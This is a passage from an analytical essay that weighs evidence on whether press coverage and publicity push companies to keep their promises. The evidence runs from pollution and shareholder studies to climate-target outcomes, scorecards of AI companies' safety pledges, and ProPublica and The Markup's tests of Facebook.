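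Complaints about some plants might have drawn inspectors away from others and merely moved pollution around. Buntaine and colleagues tested this by targeting 95% of plants in some cities and 70% in others. Plants that drew no complaints did not pollute more in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities. Average sulphur dioxide levels in the air were 3.5% lower in the 95% cities, although that difference is only weakly significant.

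The experiment also shows how easily public data can mislead. The monitors flagged 12,596 violations, but only 5,366 remained after graduate students checked for equipment errors and production shutdowns. A reporter relying on the raw feed would have wrongly accused many plants, even though the rule set a numerical limit and the evidence was hourly readings.

### Which audience matters

The studies above measured how often companies broke rules. Dyck and colleagues asked whether Russian companies backed down after newspapers reported their mistreatment of shareholders. They began with a weekly bulletin in which the investment bank Troika Dialog listed corporate decisions that might harm outside investors. After removing updates, trivial cases and unclear ones, they had 98 cases from December 1998 to July 2002.

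Many of these decisions were legal. In 1999 the oil company Tomskneft announced on the day of a shareholders' meeting that it had moved the meeting to a distant place. Most shareholders could not get there in time, and those who did approved a new share issue that diluted everyone else's holdings. Even where the law forbade such conduct, the courts were easy to corrupt. So a Russian company in this period had little to fear except damage to its reputation and the occasional official, and its position was more like that of a company breaking a voluntary pledge than that of an American factory under OSHA.

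In 28 of the 98 cases, the company at least partly reversed its decision within about a year. Companies did so in 59% of the 17 cases that the *Wall Street Journal* or the *Financial Times* had covered, and in 22% of the others. After Dyck and colleagues controlled for the severity and type of the abuse, the company's size and its share of foreign ownership, each additional article in the two newspapers still raised the chance of a full reversal by about five percentage points.

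Coverage in Russian newspapers had no detectable effect. This was true even of *Vedomosti*, a joint venture of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, which should have been about as credible as its owners but had only Russian readers. Dyck and colleagues infer that companies cared more about the audience, in this case foreign investors, than about the newspaper's credibility. That seems reasonable, but with so few cases, the method could easily have missed a modest effect of the Russian press.

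Severe abuses may both attract reporters and provoke successful resistance, in which case coverage would accompany reversals without causing them. To address this, Dyck and colleagues used the shareholdings of the Hermitage Fund, which lobbied the foreign press about companies it had invested in. They used its holdings at the end of 1998, before most of the abuses, to predict coverage, and found that the predicted coverage still had an effect on reversals.

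This method assumes that the fund influenced companies only through the press, which is doubtful. Hermitage also sued companies and lobbied officials. In its campaign against the gas company Gazprom, it gathered the support of shareholders with 10% of the votes, enough to demand an independent audit. Press stories helped persuade them, but an energetic shareholder would probably have won some concessions without any stories. So the method largely rules out grave abuses as the explanation for the result, but it doesn't separate the effect of the newspapers from that of the fund's other actions.

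Dyck and colleagues also tried to identify who brought about each of the 28 reversals. They name regulators in 36% of cases, politicians in 14%, people already opposing the decision in 29%, and the company itself in 21%. The company therefore changed course without obvious outside intervention in only about six cases. Their figures imply that about 18 of the 28 reversals had received no coverage in the two foreign newspapers, so the breakdown describes how Russian companies came to back down in general more than how they responded to the press.

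According to William Browder, the head of Hermitage, Russia's securities regulator asked him several times to raise particular points in the press, because the regulator could not be seen to start a fight with powerful businessmen but could respond to a public scandal. By his account, press coverage gave the regulator a pretext to use its own power.

In the United States, workers seem to have been the important audience. Johnson found that workplaces improved after a neighbour's bad press only where trade unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. He suggests that workers use such stories to demand safer conditions. This is consistent with a 1984 experiment he cites, in which workers who learned about the dangers of their jobs wanted higher pay and were more likely to quit. If managers had instead been reacting to a sign that OSHA was becoming stricter, they should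 have concentrated on the rules that the press release mentioned, but they improved at least as much on the others.

Chinese plants that made finished goods might worry about their image with consumers, but they responded about as much as other plants, so customers do not seem to have driven the results there. None of these studies found that customers were the main influence, although campaigners usually mention them first. Similarly, an AI company that depends on scarce engineers may have more to fear from a story its staff believe than from one that upsets its users.

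Publicity sometimes fails to change what companies do. Heese and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Core and colleagues, which found that companies did not change executives' pay in response to press coverage. Richard Grasso's fall at the New York Stock Exchange may therefore be a memorable exception.

### Whether companies learn

If publicity deters companies, abuses should become rarer as managers see what happens to others. In Russia, the share of companies that committed an abuse in a given half-year fell from 4% to less than 1% over the period, and among companies in which Hermitage had held shares it fell from 15% to zero. Dyck and colleagues conclude that managers had learned to fear the foreign press. But Russia was also recovering from the 1998 financial crisis, when managers had unusual opportunities to cheat, and the Hermitage companies had more room to improve because their abuse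 rate started higher.

The data end in July 2002, when Troika Dialog stopped publishing its bulletin because clients who disliked the bad publicity had lobbied against it. Companies that fear exposure may improve their conduct, or they may act against whoever is exposing them. Dyck and colleagues warn against applying their numbers elsewhere, because Russian companies in those years were desperate to borrow abroad again and were novices at public relations. A more experienced company would run its own publicity campaign.

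The Chinese experiment shows learning more clearly because its control group faced the same economy. The effect of complaints appeared within a few weeks and grew for several months before levelling off. It came almost entirely from plants that had broken the limits in the seven weeks before the experiment began. Plants with clean records had little to change, so a study with a different share of offenders would find a different average effect.

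None of these studies shows what happens after the publicity stops. Buntaine and colleagues ended their complaints in December 2020, and Johnson followed workplaces for three years while OSHA kept issuing press releases. This gap matters for pledges, which may run for decades. The newspaper closures suggest that improvements would not last, since conduct got worse when a long-standing source of scrutiny disappeared.

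### Broken promises in the laboratory

None of the studies above involves a company contradicting its own promise, but laboratory experiments on "corporate hypocrisy" (a company claiming to be something it is not) do. Participants read a company's statements about its social responsibility alongside reports of behaviour that conflicts with them, then rate the company. These experiments measure people's opinions of a company rather than its conduct.

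In their first experiment, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) varied whether a company's statement came before or after behaviour that conflicted with it. Participants judged the company more hypocritical when the statement came first. The impression of hypocrisy made them think the company less responsible and like it less, so a statement could do the company more harm than good. This supports the idea that a pledge makes later misconduct more damaging to a company's reputation. It also means that a company can reduce the risk by making its promises only after the bad news is out.

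The second experiment varied how abstract the company's policy statement was, and the right level of abstraction reduced the risk of speaking first. Vague wording may therefore soften the public's reaction to a breach as well as make the breach harder to prove. If so, a reporter who presses a company to be specific also makes breaking the promise more damaging to the company.

In a third experiment, the researchers tried "inoculation", a technique from persuasion research in which a speaker prepares the audience for an attack. Inoculation reduced the impression of hypocrisy whether the company's statement came before or after the conflicting behaviour. A clause in which a company reserves the right to change its policy if competitors do not follow may work in a similar way, because it warns readers that the company might abandon the policy, and a later story about the change then reveals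 less. Nobody seems to have tested such clauses directly, so this is a guess based on the inoculation result.

In *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information*, Lewin and Warren report six studies of how people react when news reports contradict a company's own account of its corporate social responsibility (CSR). They distinguished companies that had fallen short of a goal from companies whose actions revealed a different motive, such as one that promises to fight climate change while lobbying against environmental rules. Both kinds of conflict made people see the company as hypocritical and post harsh comments on social media. Such posts can carry a story to people who never saw the original, so other audiences are more likely to hear of the breach and the damage is greater when they do.

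These experiments can isolate the effect of a promise because the researchers decide who reads what. But participants give up nothing by rating a company poorly. As with boycotts, angry people may go on buying, so a fall in ratings is weak evidence of a fall in sales. The experiments also don't test whether managers would notice the anger and decide that it costs the company more than keeping the promise would.

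### From broken laws to broken pledges

The field studies measure conduct but don't involve promises, which only the laboratory studies examine, without measuring conduct. Applying either kind of study to voluntary pledges therefore requires assumptions about what it left out, and the differences between the study settings and such pledges mostly suggest a weaker effect.

The most important of these is the presence of officials with power over the company. In China, publicity worked by prompting action from regulators who could inspect and penalise a plant. In Russia, regulators and politicians were behind half of the reversals. American employers knew that OSHA could inspect them too, though Johnson's evidence suggests that they were more worried about their workers. When a company breaks a voluntary pledge, there is often no such official, and a story can only draw attention to that gap.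 Coverage may plausibly lead politicians to threaten new laws, which a company might avoid by keeping its word, but that threat is slower and less certain than the threat of inspection.

It is also harder to establish whether a company has kept a safety pledge. OSHA's inspectors had measured the breaches, and Chinese regulators published hourly emissions data, but safety pledges seldom come with such measurements. Keeping a pledge may also cost far more than fitting a guardrail or switching on a filter.

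Some evidence, however, suggests that publicity also affects lawful conduct. In the Russian cases, companies backed away from decisions that broke no law, and toxic releases rose after newspapers closed, though many of those releases were presumably legal. The laboratory studies suggest that the public resents a broken promise as well as the conduct itself. Press scrutiny might therefore enforce a voluntary pledge more easily than it could stop an equally harmful practice the company had never mentioned. This is the best reason to expect press scrutiny to work on pledges, but it rests on ratings by participants in experiments and on a few dozen Russian companies.

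Better evidence would be difficult but possible to collect. Johnson compared thousands of workplaces, and the twelve AI developers in Zhu's study are far too few for his method. The Chinese design would transfer more easily. Researchers could list overdue pledges from many industries, choose half at random, and publicly ask the companies about them. First, somebody would have to record which pledges had come due and what had happened to them. Government agencies keep such records for violations of law, but no agency is responsible for tracking voluntary pledges, although researchers have begun to do so for climate targets whose deadlines have passed.

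## Counts of pledges kept, missed and dropped

An emissions target has a number and a year, so once the year has passed, somebody can check whether the company hit it. Many companies set early targets for 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) reports the results for 1,041 of these companies. Together they directly emitted 2.5 billion tons of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world's total. Nobody has a comparable record for AI companies, whose pledges seldom name a number or a date, but several groups have scored or questioned them.

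### Climate targets that ended in 2020

Jiang and colleagues took the targets from an annual survey in which CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project) collects climate data from companies. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it buys. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

They then sorted the companies by what each had told CDP. A company "achieved" its target if it reported full progress, and "failed" if it was still reporting on an unmet target in 2021. A target "disappeared" if the company kept answering CDP's survey but stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having met it.

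| Outcome | Companies | Share of all | Issued a press release on the outcome | Had media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Most companies reported meeting their targets. At least one trade report swapped the study's success and failure figures, so second-hand versions need checking.

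The failure rate of 8.5% is almost certainly too low. Jiang and colleagues could compare targets with actual 2020 emissions for some of the companies that went silent, those that had promised to cut their total emissions, and found that 63.2% of them would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies that went silent, about 290 companies would have missed their targets, or 28% of the sample.

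Some disappearances did not hide a failure, because the company had replaced its 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year. As a group, the companies that went silent cut emissions about as much as those that met their targets, but they were more likely to have fallen behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020. In the energy sector, only two companies missed their targets, but 39% let them disappear, the highest share of any industry.

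The method also misses some targets that disappeared. Many companies had several targets, and Jiang and colleagues counted a company as a success if it met one and failed none, even if another had disappeared. The outcomes also all come from the companies' own reports. Jiang and colleagues checked them against emissions cuts and found that the companies counted as failures had cut less, but the companies reported those cuts too.

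### How little of this became public

None of the 88 companies that missed their targets issued a press release about it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of them. The company acknowledged the failure in 26 of these reports, and 16 of those did so explicitly, with words such as "failed" or "missed". Readers of the other reports would have had to find the old target and compare it with the new figures.

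The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, the food company Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three were among the sixteen companies that explicitly admitted failure in their reports. The press covered none of the other 72 failures. Reporters covered all twelve companies that announced a success by press release. As with accounting fraud, they mostly reported what someone else had already made public.

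The search behind these figures was narrow. Jiang and colleagues searched two news databases for headlines that combined an environmental word, a word such as "target" or "pledge", and a word for success or failure, then checked the results by hand. This would have excluded stories that mentioned a missed target only in the body text. The words for failure were "fail", "miss", "short of", "shy of" and "behind", so the search probably also excluded articles about companies that had "scrapped" or "abandoned" a target. The zero for disappeared targets is therefore less informative than it looks. The search also stopped at the end of 2021, less than three months after CDP gave investors the 2020 data.

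Even so, coverage was clearly rare. The press covered 7.6% of the successes and 3.4% of the failures, and with only 88 failures, that difference could be chance. The search would have had to miss a great deal of coverage for scrutiny to have been routine in either group.

The media covered more companies for announcing a 2020 target (89) than for its outcome (51). Downs's attention cycle would predict this, although a new target is also easier to report because the company chooses when to announce it and usually wants the publicity.

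### What missing a target cost

Jiang and colleagues looked for four kinds of penalty for companies that failed to meet their pledges and found no significant penalty of any kind. They measured share prices and trading in the three days around the release of the CDP data, the company's sustainability report and any news story. They also compared companies that failed with companies that succeeded, before and after October 2021, on environmental proposals from shareholders, the tone of media coverage, and environmental scores from two rating agencies.

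Jiang and colleagues tested whether observers had known about the failures but forgiven them because the targets were ambitious, because of the pandemic, or because emissions seemed unimportant in some industries. They also tested whether observers had reacted earlier, when companies reported slow progress. They concluded that none of these explained the result. The only penalty they found was lower environmental scores from the rating agency MSCI for companies that had missed unambitious targets.

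Hardly any customers or employees can have heard of these failures, so the absence of a penalty doesn't show that the public is indifferent to broken climate promises. Investors and rating agencies could have known, because CDP sent investors the data on October 11, 2021, and rating agencies assess companies' environmental records. They either did not look or did not care. The data end in 2021, so a slower reaction remains possible.

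Companies did benefit from announcing their 2020 targets. Their share prices did not move significantly, but over the longer term the tone of their media coverage improved, as did their scores from both rating agencies. If announcing a target brings praise and missing it has no consequences, a company has good reason to announce targets that it doesn't intend to meet. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records. Those companies may have noticed this incentive, or, more simply, the greenest companies may have volunteered first.

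### Whether coverage went with kept targets

Some figures suggest that press attention helps. Jiang and colleagues split the companies in half by how much media coverage their greenhouse gas emissions received between 2017 and 2019. In the half with more coverage, 64% met their targets, compared with 58% in the other. Targets were also less likely to fail or disappear in countries with a freer press.

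But these are simple comparisons, and the groups differ in other ways. Large companies attract more reporters and can afford more engineers. Countries with a free press tend to be rich and to have reliable courts. Jiang and colleagues found higher success rates in countries with common-law systems, which they associate with a strong rule of law, and failures were slightly rarer in developed economies. Any of these differences could produce a gap of six percentage points even if press coverage had no effect.

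Companies were less likely to meet their targets where the law requires them to disclose environmental information (57%, compared with 71% elsewhere) and more likely to let them disappear (34%, compared with 22%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it openly, and that the successes reported in countries without such laws may be less reliable. If the first suggestion is right, scrutiny can lead a company to stay silent instead of admitting failure, much as Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts for some companies.

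After headlines mentioned their missed targets, FedEx shares fell 4.2% and Kraft Heinz shares 5.8% relative to the market, measured from the day before the story to ten trading days after it. Both companies also received environmental proposals from shareholders in the following year. Two cases are weak evidence that such headlines bring a penalty that the other 85 companies avoided. Other news can move a share price over twelve trading days, and the study's main tests, which used three days, found no reaction. Large, well-known companies also receive shareholder proposals often.

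If the press did cause those losses, it punished two companies that had been honest, a risk that Jiang and colleagues point out. They also see a benefit in the FedEx case, because the company had explained that sustainable aviation fuel was scarce, and several news and industry articles then covered the shortage. Other companies could learn from a failure reported in that much detail.

These counts are most useful for judging scale. Almost none of the missed targets were reported in the press, so coverage couldn't have shamed those companies into repairing the failures. The study's data also don't show how many of the 633 successes came from fear of bad press. A company that met its target for that reason would look the same in the data as one that had an easy target or whose electricity supplier happened to close its coal plants. Separating these causes would take a natural experiment like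 the newspaper closures.

### Scoring the White House commitments

To measure how well AI companies had kept their White House commitments, Wang and colleagues drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the text of the commitments and looked for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13%.

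Scores varied widely by subject. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that made no such products got the points automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%. The average was 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for instance by paying rewards. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit only the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, and no company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

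The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. The members may take their promises more seriously, but they are also mostly very large companies that can pay people to write policy documents, and the forum publishes reports partly to help companies comply.

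A company's score therefore depends on both what it publishes and what it does, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, outside analysis and news reports, which they considered fairer because each company then controlled its own score. As a result, if a newspaper had proved in 2024 that a company was ignoring one of its commitments, the company's score would not have changed.

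The researchers also gave credit for any suitable step, even if the company was doing something else that worked against the same commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. OpenAI's 83% means it had published evidence of some relevant step on 25 indicators, which is a much weaker standard than keeping 83% of its promises.

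The scores also do not show whether the pledges changed anything. A company that was already testing its models for dangerous abilities before July 2023 got the same credit as one that started because of the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges report after six months what they have done about each one, so that outsiders can see what the pledge added.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 AI models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, and for only nine had the developer published the results by launch day. The companies may have run many more tests in private. Counting by model also makes a company look worse if it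 publishes results for its main model but not for a dozen minor versions.

Scorers also have to choose which promise to score, because companies often make overlapping ones. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said these met its commitments under what it called the White House Accord. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that this is plausible but judges that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. The same four agreements could therefore count as a kept pledge or a walk-back, depending on which promise the scorer chose.

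### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, in areas ranging from safety testing to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

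Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, though the text of the report also lists a C+ for OpenAI. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pause commitments, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

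The institute had more evidence than Wang and colleagues because it accepted news reports, and it credits investigative journalism with an important role in revealing what companies had not disclosed. Five companies also returned its questionnaire, but xAI, for the first time since the index began, did not. Still, most of the evidence came from the companies themselves, and the institute had to assume that their official reports were true. It did not grade how well they protect their model weights because they disclose too little about it.

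The grades are hard to interpret for two reasons. The experts could weigh the indicators in each area as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell why a company got a D rather than a C. The institute also has strong views on the subject. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, and another is whether the company filled in the institute's questionnaire. One of the seven experts leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

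A company that thinks a ban on superintelligence would be a mistake can fairly object to losing marks for that view. But two indicators out of 37 can hardly explain why no company scored above a C+. The finding about pause commitments depends least on the institute's opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's framework. It also agrees with Zhu's separate count of changes to such frameworks.

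Scorecards help the press by turning scattered documents into a story. In the month the index came out, Iowa Public Radio's short item *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that, according to an outside review, leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Wang and colleagues cite research, based on interviews with companies and campaign groups, which found that an older ranking of technology companies, the Corporate Accountability Index, gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use.

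It is doubtful that the publicity has improved the grades so far. The Future of Life Institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, Reuters and many others among the outlets that covered the previous edition, in December 2025. Of the eight companies that appeared in both editions, four got a lower grade in July 2026, three got the same one and only Meta improved. The grades aren't fully comparable, because the institute added two indicators on real-world harm and a new expert between editions. The companies might also have got even lower grades without the coverage.

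### Asking the companies directly

In February 2024, AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord at a security conference in Munich to protect that year's elections from deceptive AI-generated content. It had 27 signatories by the time the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, checked on it a year later. The accord's eight commitments included being transparent with the public, but it had no rules on how to report progress.

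The signatories had three chances to explain what they had done. In May 2024 Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to ask them, and 85% of the companies gave him some information. Their replies covered only three quarters of the commitments on average. In September they could post an update on the accord's website, and fewer than half did. In December the Brennan Center emailed all 27 to ask what specific actions they had taken on each commitment, and only 12 answered. These figures come from the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

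About the same share of companies had answered *MIT Technology Review*'s questions on the White House commitments as answered the senator's. Companies may therefore be nearly as willing to answer a reporter as a senator, and more willing to answer a reporter than a research group. But the magazine wrote to a handful of large companies with big press offices, while the Munich signatories included much smaller firms. The Brennan Center's request also came at a bad time, a week before Christmas and after the American election, and it asked companies to add to answers they had already given elsewhere.

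The audience seems to have affected the quality of the answers as well as their number. Google told the public in general terms, on the accord's website, that it supported media literacy. Its reply to the senator listed election information panels, €25 million for media literacy and support for a fact-checking fund. The Brennan Center rated the commitment as partly met based on the website statement and as met based on the reply to the senator.

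Some companies answered the Brennan Center without saying much. Amazon (2025) replied twelve days after the deadline. It described its security features and its work on watermarking, but did not go through the numbered commitments as the Brennan Center had asked, or mention elections. Arm, which designs computer chips, sent a single paragraph. The Brennan Center had also asked companies that signed the White House commitments about those, and Google answered them one at a time, with examples for each. Google's reply could be more useful to a reporter than the other two because it contains specific claims that can be checked.

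The ratings have the same weakness as the scorecards. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that its researchers took the companies' claims as true without checking them, so a high rating reflects what a company said it did. A company that sent no report got the same rating, "Commitment not met or no information provided", as a company that left a commitment out of its report. About two thirds of those ratings were for missing reports.

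Three months after the conference, CyberScoop, a news site that covers cybersecurity, reported that policymakers and researchers had not yet seen enough concrete action on this pledge. The senator sent his letter at about the same time, and the companies also faced pressure from his powers and the approaching election. The Brennan Center's ratings would not show whether the article prompted anyone to act.

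### Responses to outside evaluations

Government institutes, universities and specialist organisations test AI models and, like reporters, publish unwelcome findings about them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, counted how companies responded to such findings. Stephen Casper and his co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 separate findings. They classed 211 as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that pointed to a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

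Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly documented it as a response to the finding.

That last condition is strict, because a company that fixes a problem without saying so, or lists the fix among fifty others in the notes to its next model, counts as not having responded. Companies have reasons to do this, since crediting an outside tester draws attention to the original fault. The share of findings that companies ignored is therefore probably lower than 86%, perhaps much lower. Still, in most of these cases the public could not tell whether the company had acted as safety frameworks promise.

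The result applies only partly to the press. Evaluators and companies often work together, so a company may already know about a finding and have started fixing it before the report comes out. A newspaper story usually gives less warning and reaches more people, which could make a company more likely to respond publicly or to call its lawyers. Researchers could start with the 179 findings and check which reached the news and whether companies answered those more often, although the most alarming findings would probably get both more coverage and more fixes.

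Governments rarely stepped in where companies had not visibly responded. Casper and his co-authors found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

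## Reporters who tested technology companies' promises themselves

Unlike most outside evaluators, reporters usually test a finished product as a customer would, and the company learns of the test when they ask for comment. They need little more than a published promise and an account. Reporters ran two well-documented tests of this kind on Facebook and a more recent one on Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. They have also checked Apple's promises about its suppliers, which is much harder because it requires access to factories.

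### How the method works

The reporter works out from the wording of a promise what a user would see if the company were breaking it, then tries to produce that result. If a website has promised to reject discriminatory advertisements, she submits one and sees whether it is accepted. She records the result, asks the company to explain it, and publishes both. The company often then announces a fix, which gives her a new, dated promise to check. She later repeats the test with the same settings, so that a different result reflects a change in the product and not in the test.

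How much a clean result proves depends on the number of attempts. If a fault appears with probability p on each attempt, the chance of missing it in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears one time in ten, a reporter who makes thirty attempts has about a 4% chance of missing it. If it appears once in 500 attempts, the reporter will probably miss it, and would need about 1,500 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A reporter can make thirty attempts in an afternoon, but 1,500 would take software or a lot of volunteers. Testing by hand can therefore show that a company has hardly begun to keep a promise, but it cannot easily distinguish a well-kept promise from one that the company breaks now and then.

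### Facebook's housing advertisements

In October 2016 ProPublica bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at people looking for a house. It used Facebook's menu to hide the ad from anyone with an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic people, a label Facebook assigned based on the pages and posts people liked. According to ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, Facebook approved the ad in 15 minutes. American law has banned housing ads that express a racial preference since 1968, and Facebook's own policies forbade advertisers from using its targeting options to discriminate. Other publishers had found ways to screen such ads, including the *New York Times*, which had used software and human reviewers since a lawsuit in 1989.

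*Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016) reported that, two weeks after the story, Facebook said it would stop letting advertisers filter by ethnicity in ads for housing, jobs or credit. No law specifically required it to screen ads with software, but it promised to build a system that would. In February 2017 it announced that the system was ready. Facebook would reject ads in those three areas that targeted racial categories, and advertisers who used other categories would have to certify that they were obeying the law. The *Washington Post* ran the headline "Facebook cracks down on ads that discriminate".

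That November, ProPublica bought an ad with the same targeting as the year before, this time for a fictional apartment. The 2016 ad had appeared in Facebook's housing categories without advertising a home, so the company could less easily object to the new test. Facebook approved the ad within minutes. ProPublica then bought dozens more rental ads, hiding them from groups including Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high school children and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved them all within three minutes, except one that excluded people interested in Islam, which took 22 minutes. Facebook never showed the certification screen it had promised.

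Ami Vora, a vice president at Facebook, told ProPublica that this was "a failure in our enforcement" with a technical cause, and that the system had flagged millions of ads in the three areas. That may well be true, but the system can hardly have been working on rentals. If it had caught even one rental ad in ten, the chance of two dozen ads all getting through would have been only about 8%.

The retest mattered because official attention had faded. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the fair housing law, had begun examining Facebook after the 2016 story but had since closed its inquiry. Eight days after ProPublica published the new results, Facebook temporarily stopped all advertisers from excluding racial groups, according to Reuters' *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017). Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, explained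 the decision in a letter to African American members of Congress. Lawmakers were therefore pressing the company too, but about the news report. The retest seems the most likely cause of the November decision. The remedy was also sturdier than the one Facebook had promised a year earlier, because it disabled the feature instead of relying on a filter that could fail.

Fair housing groups sued Facebook in 2018 after running similar tests. ProPublica tried again at that point and found that Facebook had kept its promise on race, rejecting a housing ad aimed at African Americans and job ads targeted by race. But ProPublica and the housing groups could still hide an ad from people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network, which comes close to hiding it from Hispanic people.

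Legal action closed more of that gap than the reporting had. In March 2019 Facebook settled with the housing groups and other plaintiffs, agreeing to a separate system for housing, job and credit ads in which advertisers could not target people by age, gender or postcode. HUD, which had taken up the matter again, charged the company the same month. In June 2022 the company, by then called Meta, settled with the Justice Department, paid a $115,054 penalty and agreed to change how its software chose who saw housing ads. This was nearly six years after ProPublica's first ad. The penalty was trivial for Meta, so the main concession was the changes to its advertising system, which covered kinds of exclusion that Facebook had never promised to stop.

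### Facebook's political groups

In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a Senate hearing under oath that the company had stopped recommending political groups to its users. Facebook's own research had linked its recommendations to the growth of extremist groups. The company repeated the promise on January 6, 2021, the day of the Capitol attack, and again five days later.

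Nobody outside Facebook can see what it recommends to other people, so The Markup, a newsroom that covers technology, paid a national panel of Facebook users to share data from their feeds automatically. *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (January 19, 2021) reported that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most often to more than 1,900 panelists in December 2020 were political. Among panelists who had voted for Donald Trump, political groups made up almost a quarter of the top 100 and half of the top ten. The administrator of one of these groups had posted an event called "#StormTheCapitol".

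The panel was older, whiter and better educated than the US population, and it had only 508 Trump voters, so it is a poor guide to how many Americans saw such recommendations. These limits matter much less in judging whether Facebook broke its promise, since the company had promised not to recommend political groups to anyone.

Facebook replied that it had a clear policy and was investigating. People could later check this reply against the company's internal work logs, which became public after a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave them to Congress. According to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021), which describes the logs, a Facebook team began investigating on the day the story ran, and the company escalated the problem for Zuckerberg to review. Six days later an employee declared it "mitigated". Senator Ed Markey did not write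 to demand an explanation until the next day, according to The Markup's *Lawmaker Questions Facebook on Broken Election-Related Promise* (2021).

This is far better evidence that reporting prompted a fix than the usual case, where a correction simply follows a story, because the logs tie the work to the article and the work came before the senator's letter. But the article was not the only pressure on Facebook. Markey had already criticised the company in the original story, two members of the House had written to Zuckerberg about the Capitol attack, and Facebook was facing perhaps the worst publicity in its history. In a quieter month, the same findings might not have gone further than a junior engineer.

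The logs also show why the promise failed. Facebook constantly updated a list of political groups, but its recommendation systems worked from copies that could be one or two days old. Facebook also judged a group by its last seven days of content, so a group that posted nothing political for a week came off the list and could be recommended again. About 12% of the list turned over this way, and this turnover accounted for almost 90% of the views of political recommendations that Facebook counted. The Markup had found the fault without knowing any of this. It judged groups by their names, descriptions, rules and posts, which is closer to what a user would mean by a political group.

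On January 27, a week after reporters caught Facebook breaking its temporary promise to stop recommending political groups, Zuckerberg told investors that the company would stop permanently. At first, both the panel's data and Facebook's own figures suggested that the recommendations had almost vanished. The Markup kept the panel running and in June published a retest covering February to the start of June, *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021). It found that only one of the top 100 groups was now political, down from 12. But just under a third of the 2,315 panelists had received at least one recommendation for a group that supported a politician or party.

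Facebook objected that political groups made up 0.2% of the groups it had recommended to the panel, and that it had recommended more than three quarters of these political groups to only one person. Its figure is largely consistent with The Markup's. The panel received recommendations for more than 460,000 groups, or about 200 per person. If 0.2% of those were political, each person would get 0.4 on average, and about a third would get at least one.

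The more useful comparison is between 12 groups and one, because The Markup applied the same method both times. Even that fall could have more than one cause, since fewer people were probably joining political groups in spring 2021 than in the month after a disputed election. The count of a third has no January equivalent, and it came from a keyword search for the names of politicians and parties, which The Markup expected to miss many political groups. I read the two results together as evidence of a real fix that fell short of an absolute promise.

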